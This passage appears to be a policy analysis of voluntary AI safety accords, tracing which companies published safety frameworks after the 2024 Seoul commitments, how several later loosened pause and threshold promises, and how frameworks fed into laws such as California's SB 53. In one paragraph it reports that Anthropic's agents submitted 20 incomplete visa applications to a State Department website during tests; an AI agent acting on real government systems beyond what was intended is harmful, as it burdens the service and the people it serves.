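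Wang and colleagues' third recommendation is public verification, for example through a report six months after signing on what each company did for each commitment. They want this partly to learn whether companies acted differently than they would have without the commitments, which they cannot tell from their own scores. They praised Anthropic's existing web page matching its actions to its promises as a model, but did not endorse every claim on it.

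The Brennan Center proposed that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits and that a board of outside experts supervise the auditors. The 2026 accord, by contrast, allows a company to pay its own auditor.

Suppose the 2023 signatories had promised to report how many people could copy the weights of their best model, at signing and every six months afterwards, and to let an outside assessor confirm the figure. If one company's number fell from 400 to 40, a scorer would know that something had changed and roughly when. If it had been 40 all along, the scorer would know that the promise had been easy to keep. Comparing the figures with those of companies that had not signed would give some idea of whether the accord caused any change.

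A precise item can still miss the part of a safeguard that matters. The 2026 accord's December deadline for hiring an auditor is precise, but it does not cover the audit's quality.

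## Before and after the 2024 Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 each promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Outsiders can check which companies had a framework before Seoul and which had one by the Paris summit. This provides a baseline, which the scorecard of the 2023 White House commitments lacked.

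### The promise

Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit, to show that it was developing AI responsibly. The wording comes from AGORA's archived copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The second and fourth of the eight commitments are the most demanding.

In the second Seoul commitment, each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. It also promised to explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. According to an endnote, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

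In the fourth of the 2024 Seoul commitments, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They made no exception for a company whose rivals continue to develop or deploy such systems.

The other six commitments cover risk assessment, safeguards, investment in better methods, internal responsibility, public transparency and the role of outsiders. The companies could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets.

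The signatories' approaches to all eight commitments also "may evolve", as long as the companies tell the public about the changes and give their reasons. A company could therefore weaken its promise to halt development, explain why, and still claim to honour the accord.

### Who published, and when

Three of the 16 original signatories had a framework before the Seoul summit. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. Google almost certainly knew by then what it would sign, so the accord may have influenced the timing of this framework too.

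Naver, a South Korean internet company, followed in June 2024. Most of the others waited until February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, the Canadian developer Cohere and the Abu Dhabi company G42 published in the ten days or so before the Paris summit or as it opened. xAI published only a draft and did not finish it until August.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, tracks these frameworks. It also helped to invent them, so it is not neutral on whether they are a good idea. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with a published framework in the March 2025 edition, and still twelve in the latest edition, from December 2025.

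The twelve include two companies that joined the accord after Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials added organisations to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. Four companies are on METR's list but not the original: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and Minimax. Nvidia seems to have published its framework slightly late, since an earlier copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it as yet to publish when the other eleven already had.

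| Companies | Number | Framework at Seoul | Framework by March 2025 | Framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original signatories | 16 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Later signatories | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Alibaba and DeepSeek (did not sign) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published nothing by December 2025: 01.AI, Minimax, Zhipu (now Z.ai), Mistral in France, Inflection in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Instead of a frontier safety policy, IBM had published a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

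Some of the six companies have an excuse, because the Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Inflection, for example, had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. Mistral is harder to excuse because it still releases large general-purpose models. Neither Mistral nor Z.ai had published a framework by June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

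### Would they have published anyway?

Among the original signatories, the number with a framework rose from three to ten in less than nine months. The accord therefore led at most seven companies to publish one, or eight if Google published its framework because of the accord. The true number could be lower, because there are several other possible explanations for the increase.

One explanation is that companies copied those that had already published frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had shown that a company could publish one without losing customers or giving away secrets, and METR had encouraged others to do the same. Magic seems to have published for this reason. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with frameworks that September and 13 Seoul signatories that had promised one but not yet published it. Since 16 companies had signed and three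 of them already had frameworks, the fourth framework came from a company outside the accord, which must have been Magic.

Six companies published frameworks within days of a deadline, and METR's total then stayed the same for the rest of 2025. That pattern is much easier to explain if the companies were trying to meet the deadline than if they were mainly imitating each other. Companies that imitate each other usually do so at different times, so we would expect imitation to produce new frameworks throughout 2024 and 2025.

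Companies may also have been preparing for the EU's AI Act, which had passed and whose duties for general-purpose models were due to begin in August 2025. That would have given them good reason to write a framework, but no particular reason to publish it in February. Preparation for the Act is also a poor predictor of which companies published. Meta published a framework but refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Mistral signed the code but published no framework, though it may have one that the public cannot read, because companies under the code give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

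California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, would probably have required Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI to publish frameworks anyway, if they were large enough for the law to cover them. For these companies, the accord may have brought publication forward by about eleven months. Its effect could be larger if the frameworks made the law easier to pass.

Customers are a third possibility, though they seem to have influenced what some companies wrote more than when they wrote it. METR notes that Cohere and Nvidia emphasised the risks of particular uses over catastrophic risks. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, which a business would ask about before buying a model. The Seoul signatories had promised to focus on severe risks. Cohere may have met the deadline by publishing a document it needed for its customers anyway.

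Comparing signatories with companies that did not sign could overstate the accord's effect. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, had no framework before or after Seoul, so a simple difference-in-differences calculation would attribute the whole increase among the signatories to the accord. But both companies are Chinese, and the three Chinese signatories (Z.ai, 01.AI and Minimax) published no framework either, so signing made no visible difference among these five developers.

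Chinese developers may see little benefit in publishing a document for foreign readers, since they answer to a government that regulates them directly. Some had also made similar promises at home. METR's list of resources includes a Carnegie article on how China's own AI safety commitments mirror those from Seoul, and its title names DeepSeek among the companies. DeepSeek is therefore not a good example of a developer without an accord.

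The deadline itself probably mattered a great deal, because it let anyone name the day on which a company broke its Seoul promise. The agreement made at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 had no such date. Four major developers agreed there to let governments test their models before release. The following April, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The comparison isn't perfect, since giving access to an unreleased model is a bigger concession than publishing a document.

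The accord probably led several companies to publish a framework sooner than they would have, and perhaps led a few to publish one at all. These were mostly large American companies with a reputation to protect among Western governments. The accord had no such effect on Mistral or the Chinese signatories. It set no penalty for missing the deadline.

### What the companies published

A company could meet the deadline with a document that left out the difficult parts. METR recorded which elements each framework contains. Three of these elements correspond to the second and fourth Seoul commitments: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development.

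*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety frameworks of the same twelve companies. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They sorted the criteria into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

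| Company | Thresholds | Halting deployment | Halting development | Stelling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
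| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Only six of the 20 signatories had published a framework with all three elements, which were the main things the signatories promised. Three of those six (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) had frameworks before the accord. Counting only frameworks with all three elements therefore reduces the gain from seven companies to three (G42, Meta and Microsoft).

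The two assessments largely agree. Every framework with all three elements scored at least as high as every framework missing one, with Microsoft and Amazon tied. G42's third place needs a caveat because SaferAI helped the company write its framework.

The median score among the twelve frameworks was 18%, but Stelling and colleagues used a standard developed by industries with decades of practice, and they describe it as aspirational. They calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best passage on each criterion from any of the frameworks. A typical framework could therefore triple its score using only what companies have already written, although some of the copied passages might not suit the company.

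The largest gap was in governance, where the median score was 20% and copying the best practice would raise it to 75%. Boards, risk officers and auditors are familiar from banking, so companies know how to set them up. For risk analysis, even the best passages combined would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks.

Some of the low scores are for things the companies had promised in Seoul. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Outsiders cannot assess whether a model has breached such a threshold, although the Seoul text says they should be able to.

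The three companies that had frameworks before the accord averaged 29%, and the other nine averaged 16%. This fits the prediction that late joiners do less than founders. The accord may still have helped the later group, since even a framework that scores 16% gives outsiders more information than no framework. But it seems to have been much more effective at getting companies to publish frameworks than at getting them to match the leaders' scores.

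Like the scorers of the White House commitments, Stelling and colleagues graded companies' documents rather than their conduct, and the two can differ. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card.

### Grades for practice as well as paper

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also looks at what companies do. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine developers and 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. Five of the nine companies also answered the institute's survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. Each expert covered only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator.

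The index includes companies from all three groups. The averages below use the institute's overall scores, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

| Group | Companies | Grades for safety frameworks | Average overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed and published | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | B-, C+, C, C-, D | 1.78 |
| Signed, did not publish | Z.ai, Mistral | D-, F | 0.61 |
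| Did not sign | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | D-, F | 0.67 |

The companies that signed but never published did no better than those that never signed. Each group has only two companies, so the small difference between them isn't meaningful, but there is no sign that signing alone made a developer safer.

The higher average of the first group is weak evidence that frameworks work, because companies with large safety teams are more likely to write one. A framework also doesn't guarantee a higher score, since xAI has one and scored 0.65, less than Alibaba Cloud (0.87), which has none. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, and the institute concluded that xAI's thresholds were effectively non-binding because no procedure linked them to release decisions. METR had counted xAI as having thresholds and conditions for halting deployment, so a framework can include these elements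 without constraining the company much.

The index has weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, although it leaves the grading to outsiders. Its staff cannot verify what companies report about themselves, and one of the indicators is whether a company signed the Seoul commitments. Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit the way it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify many of its models, which makes some safeguards impractical. That is a reason for Mistral to publish a framework explaining how it handles severe risks without those safeguards.

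Two years after Seoul, the institute also rated Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still being implemented. Anthropic's rating was based on the company's own survey response.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Publishing a framework is much easier for a company than following it when a rival is about to release a better model. The first well-known dispute over whether a signatory had kept its Seoul promises was about a delay of a few weeks.

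Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. It said this was because the release was experimental. It published a short model card about three weeks later and added more detail at the end of April, when members of the public had been using the model for a month.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It added that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo rigorous safety checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

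Google was defending its testing, while the parliamentarians were complaining mainly about publication, so both could be right. The Seoul signatories had promised to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly and to be transparent about how they carried out the commitments, but they had not promised to do so by the day of release. That wording gives Google a defence, but the parliamentarians have the better argument about the purpose of the commitments. A safety report is much less useful to the public after the model has been in use for a month, and calling a release experimental does not reduce the risk if anybody can use the model.

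Google met the Seoul deadline for a framework nine months early, then took weeks to produce a report that had no deadline. This is only one case, but it fits the contrast between the Bletchley and Seoul promises.

### How companies loosened their frameworks

Two companies also revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, and the researchers compared the versions line by line.

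xAI's draft of February 2025 included a commitment to let outside teams test its safeguards. In the final version of August 2025, the company wrote that it "may" give outsiders fuller versions of its publications. The draft had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, which became "may notify". The draft's specific capability thresholds disappeared as well. A month earlier xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. xAI may have had a technical reason for removing them, but a company that drops a limit just after passing it ought to give one.

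Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. One threshold in the older version concerned a model that sped up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The newer version refers only to "historical rates", with no number. It also replaces three named internal councils that would oversee decisions with an "appropriate governance function", and it allows Google to consider how much risk a model adds compared with what competitors have already released.

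Version 3.0 was weaker in some ways but covered more risks. The Future of Life Institute credits Google with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models to its framework. A company can cover more risks while promising less about each. Stelling and colleagues also point out that a company may simplify its public document while improving its practice. But when it gives no reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it has learned something or become less willing to commit itself. The Seoul signatories had promised to give reasons, so failing to explain a change is a clearer breach of the accord than making one.

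In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

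There is a reasonable case for this clause. If a rival has already released a model that helps novices make a dangerous pathogen, OpenAI protects almost nobody by withholding a similar model, because anyone who wants that help can get it from the rival. But releasing a second model can still add risk, because the two models can have different weaknesses and two sources are harder to shut down than one. And if every company measures its own risk against the least careful developer, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them.

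OpenAI is not alone in this. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Even Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which then had the strongest reputation in the industry, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that doing so would then add little risk.

### Anthropic's rewrite

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now commits to considering a pause, depending on what competitors do.

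Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. It argued that if the most careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and those who stopped will lose the chance to study the most capable models. Anthropic also argued that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, and that governments had done less than it had hoped when it wrote the first version.

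This argument is coherent, but Anthropic could have made most of it in 2023. Pausing only puts a company at a disadvantage when rivals are close behind, so a promise that lapses in that situation is not worth much. Anthropic's better defence is that it has since learned that its example did not lead rivals or governments to make the same promise binding.

Anthropic followed the accord's rule about changes. Stelling and colleagues contrasted its long public explanation with other companies' unannounced edits. In return for the change, Anthropic's new policy has outsiders review the risk reports it publishes, and METR published reviews of parts of them in May, October and November 2026. The public learns more about Anthropic's models from these reviews than it did from the old promise, but the reviews cannot stop the company from training a model.

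OpenAI and Google had both added provisions about competitors to their frameworks in 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own. This order of events does not really support the view of one of the index's reviewers that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic may have made it easier for others to go further, but it was also following an existing trend.

By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable. These four are among the six companies whose frameworks had all three main Seoul elements. The institute's index does not cover the other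 two, Microsoft and G42.

Anthropic's overall grade was C+ both before and after it dropped the pledge, and it still received the best mark for its framework. In an index with 37 indicators, small improvements elsewhere can offset the loss of one important promise, so a stable grade is poor evidence that a company's promises have lasted.

The frameworks have lasted better than the promises in them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all still had published frameworks in June 2026, but they keep revising them. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to May 2025, and another four between February and May 2026. Frequent revision can help a framework keep up with the technology, but it gives rivals little reason to rely on any particular promise in it.

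Anthropic's explanation in 2026 treated a pause as something it would do alone, which suggests that the Seoul accord had not given it much confidence in its rivals. The signatories had all promised to halt development if they could not control the risks, so if Anthropic had believed the others would keep that promise, it would not have needed to worry about pausing alone. This is a problem for the theory that a joint promise lets companies be careful without falling behind. A company can still stop without having promised to, as OpenAI did when it halted the rollout of a new model in September 2026, but its rivals cannot count on that in advance.

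## Whether accords lead to binding law or delay it

A law could hold companies to promises like the ones they loosened after Seoul, but people disagree about whether accords bring such a law closer. The hopeful view is that companies try out a measure under an accord and learn what it costs, so legislators can then require it without worrying that they are asking for the impossible. The other view is that an accord forestalls a law by reducing the pressure on legislators to pass one.

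If accords lead to binding law, later statutes are likely to borrow from them. If accords delay it, bills are likely to progress more slowly after a signing, with opponents citing the accord as a reason not to pass them. An accord could also have a mixed effect, making a law more likely to pass but weaker.

### From the 2023 commitments to Biden's order

The companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 intended them to last until regulations covered much the same issues. On 30 October, Biden signed an executive order on AI. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government about the training, its protection of the model weights and the results of red-team tests. No known model had yet used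 that many operations.

The October 2023 executive order on AI would probably have come without the companies' July commitments, since the White House had announced in July that it was already working on one. The commitments may have supplied some of the order's content, because both covered red-teaming, security of model weights and information sharing. That overlap seems to give some support to the view that accords lead to binding law. But the order mostly required companies to report on their safety work rather than do more of it.

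In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports but never finished it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The voluntary promises that the order was supposed to build on remained in place. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet from June 2026, lists the end of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" among Trump's achievements.

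### How safety frameworks became law

Published safety frameworks have influenced legislation more clearly. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. In the bill's findings, legislators wrote that major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. This is direct evidence for the first view, because the legislators gave the voluntary practice as a reason for a compulsory one.

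Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December, after she and legislators agreed to align much of it with California's law. In Europe, the AI Act required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. The safety chapter of the 2025 code describes how they can do this, starting with a safety framework.

| | Framework | Incident reports | Outside assessment | Maximum penalty | Start |
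|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish it and follow it | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Disclose any use of outside assessors | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish it and follow it | 72 hours | No compulsory audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| EU code, safety chapter | Give it to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |

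Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), people in Congress were already counting Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws in June 2026. So when the six companies promised in September to hire auditors, they could expect a state to require audits. For companies covered by the Illinois law, the White House accord may have brought the first audit forward by about a year.

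On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The law firm DLA Piper says the bill's rules for frontier developers appear to draw on state laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

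The federal draft shares several thresholds with California's law. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports the same two figures in the federal draft. As in California, the draft applied to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gave them 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours in an emergency. It was stricter than California's law on audits, which licensed outsiders would carry out every six months, and on penalties, which could reach $1 million per violation per day.

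The link between the Seoul commitments and California's legislation is weak, because the bills' sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, clearly had the idea before Seoul. In February 2024, three months before the commitments, he introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to write safety protocols. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks by then. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and Wiener later introduced SB 53.

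Seoul probably also helped by giving lawmakers existing company practice to draw on. By the time California passed SB 53, ten of the original Seoul signatories had published a framework. It is much easier to call something an industry best practice, and to dismiss the objection that it would ruin companies, when ten companies do it than when two do. The same is true in Europe, where negotiators had agreed on the AI Act's main duties in December 2023 but left the details to a code. Its drafters had a growing number of company frameworks to learn from in 2024 and 2025.

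### What the legislators left out

SB 53 requires developers to publish thresholds, as the Seoul signatories had promised to do, but it does not require them to stop developing a model whose risks exceed those thresholds or prohibit them from releasing it. New York's legislature had passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the changes agreed with Hochul removed it. Of the three texts in the table, only the EU code includes a commitment not to release a model whose risks are unacceptable.

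The two state laws require roughly what companies were already doing, and much less than the companies' most demanding promise. An accord may have contributed by giving legislators a convenient standard to copy. But Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 before most of the frameworks existed, so he was already unwilling to go much further.

Companies have also used voluntary arrangements to argue for lighter state rules. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This is close to what the second view predicts, although OpenAI asked for a substitute for the state's rules, not an end to regulation. Newsom signed SB 53 the following month.

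SB 53 still improves on the accord because it requires a large developer to follow its published framework and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Seoul signatories had also promised reasons, but xAI and Google DeepMind gave none for several changes in 2025. In California, a large developer that made a material change without explaining it could now face a penalty, though the law still lets developers weaken their frameworks as long as they explain why.

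### Washington and the state laws

The federal government has mostly tried to stop states from regulating AI. Tech Times reports that the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that a second attempt to pass a ban, attached to a defence bill, also failed. In December 2025, Trump signed an order telling the Commerce Department to withhold some funding under a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states with AI laws it considered onerous. According to Broadband Breakfast, attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and by June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts. The order did not repeal any state law, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order.

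MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes the Republican Erin Houchin, who supported the June draft, warning that America could fall behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". She wanted one national standard and did not claim that voluntary promises made it unnecessary. If accords remove the pressure for law, we would expect opponents of state laws to argue that companies had already promised enough, but their main arguments were different.

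Trump's order of June 2026 is better evidence of a preference for voluntary measures. In it, he told officials to create the framework for the voluntary reviews agreed in August. According to the White House's fact sheet, nothing in the order authorises compulsory licensing or clearance before release. Semafor reported that officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before officials briefed them.

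Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, sees a pattern in which binding reviews become voluntary after the industry contacts the government. If that is right, a voluntary scheme is often a sign that the pressure for law has already failed, rather than the cause of that failure.

### The proposed regulator after 29 September

In July 2026, a FINRA-style regulator had looked quite close. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering one. 华尔街见闻's *美国考虑设立类似FINRA的监管机构，来审查顶尖AI模型*, summarising a Bloomberg report, says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped write the proposal. It adds that the regulator would have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which also supervises FINRA. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI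 Regulator*, published three days after the first of these reports, predicted that the industry and the administration could soon agree.

Officials circulated a draft executive order, two people who had seen it told The Information (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). The plan stalled before Zuckerberg drafted the accord.

The administration had not revived it by early December. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Trump's task force created a working group on the accord, run by Jay Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. At their December meeting, the signatories agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). The FINRA-style body would have been an obvious choice to write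 such standards. If an industry association writes them instead, no public agency will have to approve them.

But Clayton has also used the accord to ask for more. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he said the government must make sure the companies act on their commitments, and the task force was considering compulsory incident reports. His main example was that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests. A reporting rule would go beyond the accord. If the task force recommends one, the accord may have made it easier to propose, but the incidents would be the more obvious reason.

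Observers have mostly read the accord as a step away from regulation. Eastland wrote that it "seeks to sidestep new government rules". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts it with the June order, which the law firm thought pointed towards closer government scrutiny. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the administration held that preference before the accord, so these descriptions do not show that the accord changed anyone's mind.

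### Congress after the signing

Obernolte and Trahan split their June draft into several bills. The one with the rules for frontier developers, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

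The bill included audits two months before the accord did. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, quoted the Democrat Sam Liccardo on 17 September as saying that third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. Zuckerberg may therefore have taken the idea from the bills, choosing a measure that Congress seemed likely to require anyway and leaving out the licensed auditors, the six-month interval and the penalties. We would expect this of a company trying to forestall a law, but also of someone looking for a measure his rivals could quickly accept.

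In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote by the full House in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. From the dates alone, one could conclude that the accord delayed the bill.

The midterm elections are a much better explanation. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, so Trahan could expect better terms if she waited until January. Her new version is also stricter. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and add audits for AI systems that help build new models. The pressure for law had not disappeared. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in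 their vote.

Other legislators did not seem satisfied by the accord either. Two days after the signing, the Democrat Pramila Jayapal proposed requiring AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get approval from Congress to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker, said the accord "sets forth expectations". He did not cite it as a reason to pass or reject a law, and clear examples of legislators who did are hard to find.

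At least one signatory, Anthropic, kept asking for legislation. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, relaying Politico, describes a draft bill the company had prepared for Congress. The bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but only after persuading a federal court in Washington. Critics thought this too narrow, and developers might end up paying the evaluators. Anthropic said it had promoted these ideas since June, so signing the accord did not cause or end its support for a law.

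Democrats will still need Trump's signature in 2027, because they are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override his veto. The accord could do most to prevent a law at that stage, since Trump could call it sufficient and veto the bill. He could also agree to codify the accord's four layers on condition that the federal law replaces stricter state laws. The accord would then lead to binding law, but the public could still lose protection.

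### Enforcing a promise without a new law

A promise can sometimes bind a company under existing laws, such as the ban on deceptive business practices that the FTC enforces. Under the FTC's policy since 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC generally presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material.

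The FTC would therefore have a strong case against a signatory that advertised an audit it never had. It would have a much harder case against one that said nothing to its customers but missed the December deadline for hiring an auditor, because it would have to argue that a promise made at the White House had misled consumers in a way that affected their choices. The FTC would have almost no case over a missed board committee meeting, since the company only promised to aim to hold it.

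Even a strong case can take years to result in a fine. The FTC usually cannot impose a penalty for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012 and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking it.

The FTC has enforced voluntary promises before. Under the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield schemes, American companies could choose to certify that they followed certain privacy principles when handling Europeans' data. The FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part or had let their certification lapse. False claims were easy to detect because the government kept a public list of certified companies, whereas nobody keeps a list of audits under the White House accord.

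In AI, the FTC has so far acted on claims about products. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it scored 53% in tests. No regulator is known to have enforced a safety pledge from an AI accord in this way.

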